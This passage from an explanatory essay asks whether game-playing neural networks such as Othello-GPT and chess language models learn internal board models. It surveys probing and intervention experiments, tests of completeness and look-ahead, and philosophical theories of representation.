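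Adding these shows that *c* must be positive. The two cases with a white disc likewise show that *c* must be negative, so no such weights exist. A linear probe can't multiply whose turn it is by whose disc it is, though a probe with an extra layer can. The network's format suits Othello because the rule for legal moves is the same for both players once the discs are labelled "mine" and "yours".

### What a successful probe leaves open

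A probe's failure is weak evidence that a network lacks some information, as the first Othello probes showed. *Excess Separability* (2026) makes the same point about linear probes in general, and adds that a high probe score means little without a control.

A probe that recovers the board may compute the position itself. The moves determine the board, so if a network merely kept a copy of its input, a powerful enough probe could replay the game from that copy and get every square right. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed giving the probe a second task with random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. In one of the paper's tests on English parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference of 26 points, which the paper calls the probe's *selectivity*.

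Othello researchers mostly used a different control, a network with random weights. Such a network still preserves a lot of information about the moves, so probes on it do better than a constant guess. Any further accuracy that probes achieve on the trained network must come from its training. The success of linear probes also suggests that the network, rather than the probe, works out the board, because linear probes are much too simple to replay a game of Othello.

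Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the network, so its accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes controlled tests in which probes recovered a property with high accuracy although the network's task didn't require it. A probe would also get a perfect score on the unread board in the noughts and crosses example, even though that board has no effect on the program's moves.

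### Changing the board inside the network

Researchers use interventions to test whether the network uses the board. In the earlier example, Black opens with C5 and White can then play C4, C6 or E6. Suppose a researcher changes the activations so that the probe classifies the disc on D4 as white instead of black, but keeps the list of moves the same. On the altered board, White could play B6, C6, D6, E6 or F6. If the network's predictions depend on the board the probe decodes, C4 should disappear from them and B6, D6 and F6 should appear. If the probe has found a copy of the board that the network doesn't use, the predictions should stay the same.

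Li, Hopkins and colleagues made such changes in small steps. Let *L* measure how far the probe's reading is from the board they want. Each step changes the activations *x* in the direction that reduces *L* fastest, with a number α that sets the size of the step:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}$$

Changing a single layer is not very effective, because later layers also use the activations for earlier moves, which still fit the original board. In one example, the layer after the intervention restored the disc's old colour. The researchers therefore repeated the change at each layer from the fourth onwards.

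They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. In 1,000 cases where the altered board could occur in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 errors, against 2.68 when they left the activations alone. In another 1,000 cases, no legal game could produce the altered board, as in the D4 example, since Black always has four discs and White one after the first move. The network averaged 0.06 errors in these cases, against 2.59 when the activations were left alone.

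The impossible boards are the more informative test because a table of legal positions, like the one for noughts and crosses, has no entries for them. Othello-GPT's success on such boards suggests it works out legal moves from the contents of the squares.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the many small steps with one addition at each layer. If *p* is the probe's direction for "mine" on some square, they changed the activations to

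$$x' = x + \alpha p$$

This turned "yours" into "mine" with an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 when nothing was changed. Pushing towards "empty" erased a disc with 0.02 errors. The later layers are consumers of this record, in the sense used earlier, and "mine", "yours" and "empty" seem to match how they use it.

### When a network contains a world model

Li and colleagues' 2025 definition puts these tests into a single framework. It uses the following symbols, shown as they apply to Othello-GPT.

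| Symbol | What it stands for | In Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | The world behind the data | The game in progress |
| α | The process that turns the world into data | Writing down the moves |
| *X* | The network's input | The list of moves |
| *f*₁ | The first part of the network | The layers up to the probe |
| *Z* | The activations at that point | 512 numbers for each move |
| *f*₂ | The rest of the network | The remaining layers |
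| *Y* | The output | A probability for each next move |
| *M* | A simplified picture of the world | Each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" |
| φ₁ | A simple map from the world to *M* | Noting what is on each square |
| *g* | A simple map from the activations to *M* | The linear probe |

The network itself runs from *X* to *Y*, and the other two maps both lead to *M*:

$$W \xrightarrow{\ \alpha\ } X \xrightarrow{\ f_1\ } Z \xrightarrow{\ f_2\ } Y \qquad\qquad W \xrightarrow{\ \varphi_1\ } M \xleftarrow{\ g\ } Z$$

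There are thus two routes from the game to the simplified board. Someone can look at the game and note what is on each square, or they can write down the moves, run the first layers of the network and apply the probe. The activations contain a world model if both routes give the same result:

$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

The small circles mean "applied after", so α is applied first on the right-hand side. Real networks satisfy the equation only approximately, and Othello-GPT comes very close, with 99.6% of squares correct.

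Both maps to *M* must be simple. If *g* could be any function, it could be an Othello program that replays the moves, and every network that kept its input would then count as containing a board. Whether a network contains a board therefore depends on which maps count as simple. If only linear maps count, Othello-GPT contains a board with pieces marked "mine" and "yours", but not one with pieces marked black and white. It contains both if the probe may have an extra layer.

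The basic condition is easy to meet when a network receives the board as input. Stockfish's evaluation network and AlphaZero both do, so finding the board in their first layers would not be surprising. That representation would normally not count as *learned*, because an equally simple map could recover the board directly from the input. Finding a board is most interesting when the network receives only moves.

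Even then, part of the board may not count as learned. In Othello, a disc can change colour but never leaves its square. Let *x* be 1 if move number *t* was on square *n*, and 0 otherwise. Then for any square outside the central four,

$$e_n = 1 - \sum_t x_{t,n}$$

is 1 if the square is empty and 0 if it is occupied. This is a linear function of the input, so Othello-GPT's record of which squares are empty is not learned in this sense. Nanda and colleagues found that the network has this information almost at once. A probe for empty squares was 98.9% accurate after the part of the first layer that gathers information from earlier moves.

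The colours are different, because they depend on every flip. The exact test would be a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" trained on the raw list of moves, which Nanda and colleagues' four baselines don't include. But the 2025 definition allows a random network as a substitute for the raw input. The 2022 probes did far worse on random networks than on trained ones, which is good evidence that the network learned to work out the colours.

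A world model is *emergent* in the 2025 sense if no equally simple map recovers *M* from the output *Y*. This condition excludes networks whose task already requires them to output the model. For example, a network trained to name the colour of every disc would be expected to have those colours in its activations. Othello-GPT outputs only which moves are likely. When one square is still empty and the next player can move there, the ideal output puts all the probability on that square whatever the colours of the other 63 discs, so the board can't be recovered from the output.

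The third condition, being *causal*, comes in two strengths. A model is causally complete if it determines the whole output, which means there is a map φ₂ from *M* to *Y* such that

$$\varphi_2 \circ g = f_2$$

The weaker version requires only that *M* determine some aspect of the output, such as which moves the network treats as legal. The interventions show that Othello-GPT approximately meets this version, but it probably isn't causally complete. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network's predictions were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than its full board. Interventions still worked in these later positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without an intervention. So the network seems to use both the board and some shortcuts. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) identifies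 many units that follow compact rules about particular patterns of discs.

None of these conditions covers the effects of actions, so they don't require anything like the function *f* in the update equation. A network could meet all three and still be unable to compute the position a move would produce.

Stockfish updates its board one move at a time. Othello-GPT has only eight layers for games of up to 60 moves, so it can't work through the moves one after another in this way. It has to derive the position from the whole list of moves, as a program that stores only that list does. A researcher can add a possible move to the input to find out what board the network would hold after it, but then the researcher is trying out the move, not the network. Nanda and colleagues did find that the network records which discs the latest move flipped, which is part of what an update would need.

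Several groups have confirmed the basic finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### Chess from the text of games

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) tests whether the result holds for a harder game and for games played by people. Earlier interventions had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human games, and Karvonen suspected that the network hadn't seen enough of them. He used 16 million chess games from Lichess, about 120 times as many as the larger of the two human Othello collections.

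His networks read ordinary chess notation one character at a time, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and predict the next character. The larger one, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against Stockfish at its weakest setting. In a random sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so it was not repeating games from memory.

Karvonen used linear probes to classify each square into one of thirteen states. These were the states Shannon numbered from −6 to 6, but with pieces labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of White and Black. The best probe classified about 99.6% of squares correctly in 10,000 new games, compared with 74.7% for a probe on a random network.

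That control score looks high because so many squares on a chessboard are empty. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the pieces of a given kind and rarely reports one that isn't there. On the trained 16-layer network, it was at least 0.98 for every kind of piece. On the random network, it was between 0.47 and 0.67 for pieces but 0.82 for empty squares. Training the network therefore improved the probe's ability to identify pieces much more than overall accuracy suggests.

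To intervene, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and removed it from the activations by subtracting the probe's direction for that piece on that square. He left the text of the game unchanged. He did this in 5,000 positions and sampled five moves from the network in each.

| 16-layer network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| Without intervention | 99.9% | 40.5% |
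| With intervention | 85.4% | 92.0% |

The bottom row of the table suggests that subtracting "my pawn on c2" does more than discourage moves that start on c2. Of the moves played, 92.0% were legal without the piece but only 85.4% were legal with it, so at least 6.6% were legal *only* because the piece had gone. In Karvonen's example, the network moves a queen from d3 to c2, where its own pawn still stands on the real board, so it appears to treat the square as empty.

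The intervention was less precise than those in Othello. After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe's readings of the other pawns also became less distinct.

The chess network's representation of the board largely meets the 2025 conditions. The comparison with a random network suggests that it is learned, and Karvonen notes that the board is not a linear function of the input. It is emergent because the network outputs only the next character, and the N for a knight move can follow from many positions. The interventions show that it is causal, though not complete. Karvonen found that the network's play also depends on its estimate of the players' strength, which is not part of the board position. By changing that estimate, he raised the larger network's score from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

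### The same moves on different boards

In each of these experiments, a list of moves leads to exactly one board, so the board in the activations might be only a reorganized version of the input. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on games with different rules, so that the same list could lead to different boards.

In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. If a black disc traps three white discs, all three turn black in ordinary Othello, but the middle one stays white in NoMidFlip. The conditions for a legal move are the same in both games. The same sequence of moves can therefore stay legal in both for a long time, even though the boards differ.

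The researchers trained a network on 20 million games of each kind without labelling them. To predict well, it has to estimate which game it is seeing. Suppose both games are equally likely at some point, and the next move is one of five legal moves in ordinary Othello and one of four in NoMidFlip. Players choose at random, so the probability of ordinary Othello falls to

$$\frac{1/5}{1/5 + 1/4} = \frac{4}{9}$$

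The best prediction for the following move then combines the legal moves on both boards, weighted by 4/9 and 5/9.

Linear probes could read the boards of both games from this network, which represents them in largely the same format. When the researchers edited the network's representation of a NoMidFlip position using directions from a probe trained on ordinary Othello, the edit worked nearly as well as with a probe trained on NoMidFlip. The formats differ mainly at squares whose contents are likely to differ between the two games.

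Chawla and colleagues also tested whether the network had learned to tell the games apart. They trained one probe to estimate the probability of each game from the activations and another to estimate it from the raw list of moves. The probe on the activations did no better than the one on the moves in the first four layers, but it was clearly better from the fifth layer on, with an accuracy of about 90%. The network must therefore have computed something that a linear probe could not get from the list of moves, which is what the 2025 definition means by "learned". The argument that the board representations are learned is the same as in ordinary Othello. They are also emergent, because the network again outputs only a probability for each move.

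The network's estimate of which game is being played also affects the moves it predicts. When a list of moves fitted both games, the network initially put 48% of the relevant probability on moves legal only in ordinary Othello and the rest on moves legal only in NoMidFlip. By changing a few components in the fourth and fifth layers, the researchers could raise this share to 68% or lower it to 1%. The same kind of change to a similar control component had no effect.

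In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on two sets of ordinary Othello games, one of which used scrambled codes for the squares. The probes for the two sets at first looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, where 1 means identical directions. After the researchers rotated one set of directions, the similarity was 0.98, while random directions reached only 0.68 after the same treatment. The network had formed the same arrangement twice, in different orientations. A network can apparently hold one board in more than one format, just as a chess program can number its squares in more than one way.

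The network doesn't always represent both boards well. In a third game, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and the rules allow many more moves. The researchers expected only about 19 of 20 million random DelFlank games to still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. They trained a network on both games and gave it move lists that were legal in each. A probe read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the DelFlank board with only 67%. Pushing the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank figure to 77%. The network seems to settle early on the likelier game and track the other board only weakly. The researchers trained each network only once and used one network design, so other networks might represent the two boards differently.

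## How complete the learned board models are

Stockfish updates its board with the same few routines in every position, so its record stays exact however long or unusual the game is. If a probe can read the board from a network almost perfectly, the network might have learned something similar, or it might have learned hundreds of narrow rules that usually agree but conflict in games unlike those in its training data. On ordinary games, a probe could score about the same in either case, so researchers have studied what single units in the network do and how networks handle unusual games.

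### Many rules, one board

In a 2024 post, Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that Othello-GPT had learned "a bag of heuristics", rules of thumb that each cover a narrow case. One of their examples, which Singh and colleagues repeat, is a unit that responds if the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. The unit then pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", the label for the opponent's discs.

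The rule is often right, because a disc on A4 can trap the discs next to it. But if the disc on B4 already belonged to the player who moved to A4, the move traps discs only in other directions, and the discs on C4 and D4 keep their colours. The rule still pushes them towards "yours", so if they are "mine", other units have to outweigh it.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such rules. For each unit, they trained a decision tree to predict the unit's activation from the true board, the latest move and the discs it flipped, using at most four yes-or-no questions per prediction. They scored the trees by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the unit's average. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees for 913 of the 2,048 units scored above 0.7, so compact rules describe about 45% of that layer's units well.

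When the researchers replaced these units with their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted the units instead. They also tested whether the units did the specific jobs the trees described. A move to a given square may be legal because of discs along a diagonal or along a row or column. The researchers found the units that respond to one of these patterns and set them to zero. For squares outside the middle sixteen, this cut the move's probability to less than a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of the positions with that pattern, but in only 7.9% of those with the other pattern. Even so, the network nearly always ranked its legal moves above the illegal ones, so it must have other ways of finding them.

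Another of their experiments shows that the rules share a single record of the board. A probe read the board from the activations after the sixth layer with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then erased the directions this probe used and trained a new probe, which scored 33%, no better than guessing among three answers. The activations apparently held no second copy of the board that a linear probe could find.

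Othello-GPT therefore seems to store one board, which many partial rules write to and read from. A handwritten program also keeps the board separate from its rules, but it can use one routine for every diagonal. The network seems to have learned many diagonals separately, so damaging one rule mainly affects the positions where it applies.

### Different routes to the same position

In noughts and crosses, the sequences 4, 0, 2 and 2, 0, 4 lead to the same position, so a program with a complete model should allow the same continuations after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this to test a network without looking inside it. They took pairs of Othello openings that lead to the same board, let the network continue from one opening, and checked whether it gave every move in that continuation a probability above 1% after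 the other opening too.

Long continuations matter because the next move alone may reveal very little. The paper's example is a version of Connect Four with columns 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it keeps no record of the game.

Vafa and colleagues tested the two original Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. They also let each network play out games while replacing some of its moves with other legal moves chosen at random.

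| Training games | Passed the same-board test | Legal games with no moves replaced | Legal games with 10% of moves replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship | 0% | 100% | 5% |
| Random | 98% | 100% | 97% |

The same-board test is very strict. The researchers sampled 30 continuations for each pair of openings, and a single disagreement failed the pair. If each continuation had 30 moves, the network would have 900 chances to fail. If these were independent, a network that was consistent on 99.9% of moves would pass only about 41% of the time (0.999⁹⁰⁰). At 99%, it would almost never pass. A network with a fairly good model of the board could therefore score zero.

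The replaced moves did more damage to the championship network. After a few legal moves that an expert might not have chosen, it usually played an illegal one. Its legal play seems to have depended on staying close to expert games. The other network had learned from random games, so random legal moves were not unusual for it.

A follow-up paper, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether networks use the board when they learn something new. The researchers gave every Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks further on a small sample of games with these labels. A network that relied on the board should give the same answer for different games that reach the same board, without treating different boards as the same.

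A transformer, the same kind of network as Othello-GPT, trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 on the first requirement and 0.62 on the second, where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The training therefore did not help the network treat identical boards alike, and it made the network more likely to confuse different ones. The network was especially likely to group boards that had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained networks to output the board itself, many of the incorrect boards they produced still had exactly the right legal moves. The paper concludes that the networks often recover only "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal.

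This resembles the noughts and crosses program that used its board only to check for empty squares. But the probes on Othello-GPT recovered nearly every disc, including discs whose colour made no difference to the next move. The two results are compatible if a network can hold information that it doesn't use when it learns a new task. Yuan and Søgaard, who defend the world-model interpretation, found that the board features of their seven language models were highly similar. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier experiments. However, networks that learn from the same games might also learn the same shortcuts.

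### Exact positions in unusual games

*CHESS-WORLD-MODEL* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) directly measures how well networks can learn to update a chess board. The networks receive a list of moves and must give the position after each one. Each position consists of 75 facts, 64 about the squares and 11 about the turn, castling, en passant and the move counters, and it counts as correct only if every fact is right.

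Unlike Othello-GPT, these networks learned from the correct positions, so it is no surprise that they contain a board. The test can show whether they learned the rules for updating it. Walker and Lyons trained them on about 10 million human games from Lichess and tested them on new human games and on games of random legal moves. The random games follow the same rules, and every individual move in them also appears in the training data, but they reach positions that people rarely do. They are also much longer, averaging 328 moves (counting each player's turn separately) against 69 in the human games, so a third test set contains random games cut to human lengths.

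One of the four designs is a transformer, which can look back over the whole list of moves at every step. The other three, SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, keep a state of fixed size and update it with each move. This is much closer to how a chess program keeps its record of the board, and it helped the smaller networks. With about 8 million adjustable weights, the transformer got 74.4% of positions in human games exactly right, while the others got between 96.6% and 99.1%. At the largest size, about 35 to 43 million weights, the difference on human games almost disappeared.

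| Largest networks | Human games | Random games cut to human length | Full random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% |

The networks got at least 99.93% of positions right on human move sequences that never occurred in training, so they had not simply memorised the human games. But a program that had learned the exact rules would do equally well in all three columns.

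Long games are harder to follow than their extra chances for error would explain. Mamba-3 followed 89.4% of the shortened random games without an error. At a constant error rate, it would have followed roughly 59% of the full games without an error (0.894^(328/69) ≈ 0.59), but it followed only 10.8%.

After 500 moves, none of the four networks got a single position completely right, but they got 93% to 97% of the individual facts right, which is about two to five errors out of 75. Many of the errors concerned the counters, which run far higher in random games than in most human ones. Excluding the counters raises Gated DeltaNet's score on full random games from 61.2% to 87.4%. These networks have learned a good approximation of the update, but the approximation depends on the kind of game.

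### Boards for moves not yet made

A chess program also records positions that might arise later. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for something similar in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with a search. They studied the network alone, which takes the current board as input and gives a probability for each move. It has no separate board on which to try moves, so any record of future play has to form in its activations.

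In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Leela's network keeps a separate set of activations for each square, so the researchers could test which squares mattered to its choice of the knight move by replacing one square's activations with those from a slightly altered position. In a late layer, doing this to the destination of White's second move (h4 in this puzzle) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct first move's probability from 50% to 13%. The most important of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square that differed between the two positions, had an average effect equivalent to a cut from 50% to 37%.

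They also found a component that often passes information from the later square to the earlier one, here from h4 to g6. Blocking that one link had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles. In positions where the network rated a single line as best, a probe could read White's second move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

This is good evidence that the network's choice depends on moves nobody has made yet. But it comes from hard tactical puzzles that the researchers selected because Leela's network solved them and a weaker one didn't. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. A record of one later move also contains much less information than a record of the position it would produce.

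Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The study also reports evidence that the network considers more than one line of play, which is closer to what a search does. Its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

Information about future moves influences the network's choice, but the network can find the right move and still play another. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles that an earlier layer solved but the final output got wrong. The network still showed signs of look-ahead on these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the late layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers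 pushed the activations away from that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong.

MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, learns to look ahead by design. One part of its network turns the actual position into a list of numbers, *z*₀. A second part, *d*, takes such a list and a possible move, *m*, and produces the next list:

$$z_{k+1} = d(z_k, m_{k+1})$$

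A third part uses each list to estimate which moves are promising and who will win. MuZero's search applies *d* repeatedly to compare lines of play, so *d* serves the same purpose as the update function *f* in a handwritten program. MuZero can take as many steps as the search requires, whereas Leela's network must do all its look-ahead in one pass through 15 layers.

However, MuZero's training doesn't require its lists to record where the pieces are. Training adjusts *d* so that the estimates based on its lists are accurate. MuZero's search can follow illegal moves, because the program checks legality only in the actual position. Its states stand in for positions that have not occurred, but they may leave out anything that doesn't help to predict good moves and results.

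### Chatbots that break the rules

The psychologist Gary Marcus thinks that general language models, the systems behind chatbots, lack a proper model of the board. His 2025 essay opens with an AI-generated video of a chess game in which one player slides his opponent's pawn sideways. Marcus contrasts such systems with ordinary software, which keeps explicit records and updates them. The Decoder reports that he made the same argument to Kasparov. A language model can repeat the rules of chess because they appear in the text it learned from, but he thinks it can't follow a game because it has no internal model of the board.

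A match in June 2025 seems to illustrate his point. Robert Caruso, an engineer at Citrix, had ChatGPT play a 1979 chess program for the Atari 2600 console. ChatGPT was beaten, and during about 90 minutes of play it repeatedly lost track of the board and mixed up rooks and bishops. The console had only 128 bytes of memory, but Shannon's 256 bits for the squares would take up a quarter of that. This was a single match, and the account in IBM's *An Atari game from 1979 “wrecked” ChatGPT in chess* is in ChatGPT's own words.

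Newer models apparently still have the problem Marcus observed. A July 2026 blog post, jonathan's *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, discusses ChessBench, a test of how well language models play chess. It rates them as barely novices and says they sometimes make illegal moves because they don't reliably keep track of the game. That explanation comes from a summary written by Claude, itself a language model, so it is weak evidence about the cause.

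His explanation is harder to defend as a claim about language models in general. Karvonen's chess network, a small language model, learned only from the text of games, yet it formed a record of the board and used it. A chatbot learns from far more varied text, and its training may have rewarded an accurate board record much less.

A model can also have a fairly good record of the board and still make occasional illegal moves. If it made a legal move 99% of the time, it would still break the rules in about a third of games in which it made 40 moves, since 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67. A model can even make an illegal move when its record is correct. For example, it could correctly record its rook on a1 and its king on e1, but wrongly work out that the rook can move to e1.

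### Why a wrong board is not a missing one

A complete model of chess has to give the right position after any legal sequence of moves. Repeated failures in one kind of game show that a network lacks a complete model, even if it is nearly perfect elsewhere. The networks in Walker and Lyons's test fall short of that standard, and so does the championship Othello network.

Errors alone don't show that a network represents nothing. Cummins's LOOK-AHEAD routine recorded the wrong position, and we can call that a mistake only because the record described a position. Similarly, a person playing blindfold chess may forget that a bishop has moved and try an illegal capture, while remembering where every other piece is.

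A network's illegal moves can help show whether it has a wrong board or no board. If the board is wrong, the illegal moves should tend to be legal on that wrong board, as they were in Karvonen's network after he erased a piece from its activations. If the network has no board, its illegal moves should fit no particular position, and correcting the supposed record of the board should not make them less frequent.

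Without this test, anyone could defend the claim that a network has a partial model of the board by attributing every blunder to a different position held in its activations. That explanation is worth accepting only if a probe finds the position and the position predicts what the network does next. A list of a chatbot's illegal moves doesn't provide this evidence, so it can't show whether the chatbot was using a faulty model of the board or no model at all.

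## What follows for attributing representations to neural networks

Othello-GPT is a better test of the philosophical theories than a chatbot, because researchers have found activations that track the board and changed them. Suppose Black opens with C5, which turns the disc on D5 black. On White's turn, a linear probe classifies D5 as "yours" from the network's activations. Stockfish would record the same kind of fact with a bit. Every theory that applies to the bit also applies to the activations, but under some theories the verdicts on the two differ.

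### One disc under each theory

Cummins would look for the record's job. Editing a disc in the record changes the predicted moves to match, so the later layers use whatever board they receive as the current position. The current position is therefore the record's target, and a record that marks D5 as "mine" when it isn't would be in error. Stockfish's record has the same target, though anyone can find its job by reading the code. The two programs differ in what counts as success. Othello-GPT was trained on random games and isn't trained to win, so a wrong record explains its illegal predictions, not bad play.

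Gładziejewski and Shea would look for a structural correspondence that the network exploits, and the interventions are good evidence of one. But Stockfish also uses its board for positions that might arise, while Othello-GPT normally uses its own only for the game so far. Its later layers can work with a different position, even an impossible one, but only if a researcher inserts it. If a model requires strong decoupling, Stockfish has a model of the board and Othello-GPT has something closer to a map.

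Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for a further correspondence by projecting the directions that linear probes use for the 64 squares onto two dimensions, keeping as much of the variation as possible. Neighbouring squares appeared next to each other, and the rows and columns formed rough lines. By contrast, they expect conventional programs to scatter the squares over unrelated memory addresses and to handle neighbours with separate rules.

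Stockfish doesn't fit that description, because its routines rely on how the squares are numbered. The network's layout is less certain, because Beckmann and Queloz did not test whether the network uses it, and they note that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had found a weaker version of the pattern even with random projections of the moves. By Shea's requirement, the engine's spatial layout counts as a representation, but the network's doesn't yet.

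Dennett would ask whether we can predict the network's behavior by assuming that it knows the rules and the position and wants to name a legal move. We can, at least for the network trained on random games. Egan would describe the layers as multiplying and adding lists of numbers, and treat "D5 is yours" as a gloss. But the gloss had to fit the network as well as seem natural to people, because linear probes failed with the equally natural labels "black" and "white".

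| View | What it looks for | Stockfish's board | Othello-GPT's board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cummins | A job for the record | Found in the code | Found by intervention |
| Gładziejewski and Shea | A correspondence the system exploits | Yes, including for trial positions | Yes, but only for the game so far |
| Dretske | A history that gives the record its function | Derived meaning | Possibly original meaning |
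| Searle | A mind that understands the symbols | Derived meaning | Derived meaning |
| Dennett | Successful prediction | Believer | Believer, about a narrow task |
| Egan | A useful gloss on a calculation | Gloss | Gloss |

### Representation or lookup

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, asks whether these models work partly by processing representations or entirely by memorization and table lookup. The paper gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables behaviour that stays reliable when conditions change slightly, and the state helps cause that behaviour.

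The first condition has an exact measure. Write *H*(*z*) for the uncertainty about a feature *z*, in bits, and *H*(*z* | *R*) for the uncertainty that remains once we know the state *R*. Suppose 34 of the 64 squares on an Othello board are empty, or about 53%, and each player owns half of the discs. The uncertainty about a randomly chosen square is then 1.47 bits. A probe that is right 99.6% of the time leaves at most 0.04 bits, so the activations carry at least

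$$I(z, R) = H(z) - H(z \mid R) \geq 1.47 - 0.04 = 1.43 \text{ bits}$$

Even a network with random weights carries some information about the board. Yetman requires only that the amount be more than zero, so the other conditions have to exclude cases where the information is there by accident. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the printer's stock, because nobody's route through the city depends on that information.

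The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games appears to meet all four conditions. The version trained on championship games is a doubtful case, because a few unusual but legal moves usually led it to play an illegal one.

The position table for noughts and crosses also seems to meet the conditions for representing the board, although it finds every reply by lookup. Evidence that a network represents the board is therefore not enough to show that it does anything more sophisticated with the board than look it up in a table. Othello-GPT's success on impossible boards is better evidence that it does not rely on a table.

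### How training could supply a function

In Stockfish, bit 0 affects the choice of move because a programmer knew what it would stand for. Training can create such a link without anyone knowing. Imagine a tiny network that only has to say whether a certain move is legal. One unit has the activation *z* = 1 when D5 is "yours" and *z* = −1 when it is "mine", and the two cases are equally common. The network gives the move a probability of being legal,

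$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wz}}$$

where *w* is the strength of the link from the unit to the output. At first *w* is 0, so *p* is always one half. Suppose the move is legal in 80% of the cases where D5 is "yours" and 20% of the cases where it is "mine". Let *y* be 1 if the move is legal and 0 if not. Under the usual measure of error, training changes *w* in proportion to the average of (*y* − *p*)*z*, which is

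$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0.5)(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 - 0.5)(-1) = 0.3$$

The link grows stronger until *w* reaches about 1.39, where the network's answers are 80% and 20%. If D5 made no difference to the move's legality, the average would be zero and no link would form. The unit comes to affect the output because of what it indicates, which is very close to what Dretske required. In a real network, training shapes the unit and the link at the same time.

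Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, extend the argument to theories on which functions come from natural selection. Weights that reduce error tend to persist, as useful traits do in animals. They accept that mutations are random while training pushes the weights towards lower error, but they think this difference is irrelevant because both processes set a standard for normal and abnormal working. They don't discuss another difference, which is that natural selection favours some organisms over others, whereas training usually adjusts a single network. That could matter to a theory that ties function to reproduction, but Dretske's bird is also a single individual that learns within its lifetime.

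A more serious objection is that training rewarded Othello-GPT only for predicting moves, not for representing the board correctly. Goldstein and Levinstein reply to a similar objection about language models that representing the world can be a means to predicting the next word. Hearts acquired the function of pumping blood in a similar way, because pumping helped animals survive and selection favoured those that did. The reply works for the discs that decide which moves are legal. It is weaker for a disc whose colour makes no difference to the next move, since a mistake about that disc does not make the network's prediction worse at that point.

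If the argument succeeds, Othello-GPT's representation of the board has original meaning in Dretske's sense, and Stockfish's doesn't. This would be true even though people chose the training games and the goal of prediction. A breeder who selects dogs for their sense of smell also chooses a goal, but the meaning of what a dog smells doesn't come from the breeder. Searle would not be persuaded, since he thought his argument applied to neural networks too.

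### What the researchers contributed

The history of the probes also suggests that people don't decide what the network's states represent. Researchers first looked for black and white discs, and only later found that the network tracks "mine" and "yours". A programmer who decides that bit 0 stands for a1 already knows what the bit represents.

On the other hand, researchers chose the labels and trained the probes on correct answers from an ordinary Othello program, which people wrote. They also decided how complex a probe could be, and that choice determines whether the network counts as containing a board marked black and white. The board's content may therefore seem to depend on people after all.

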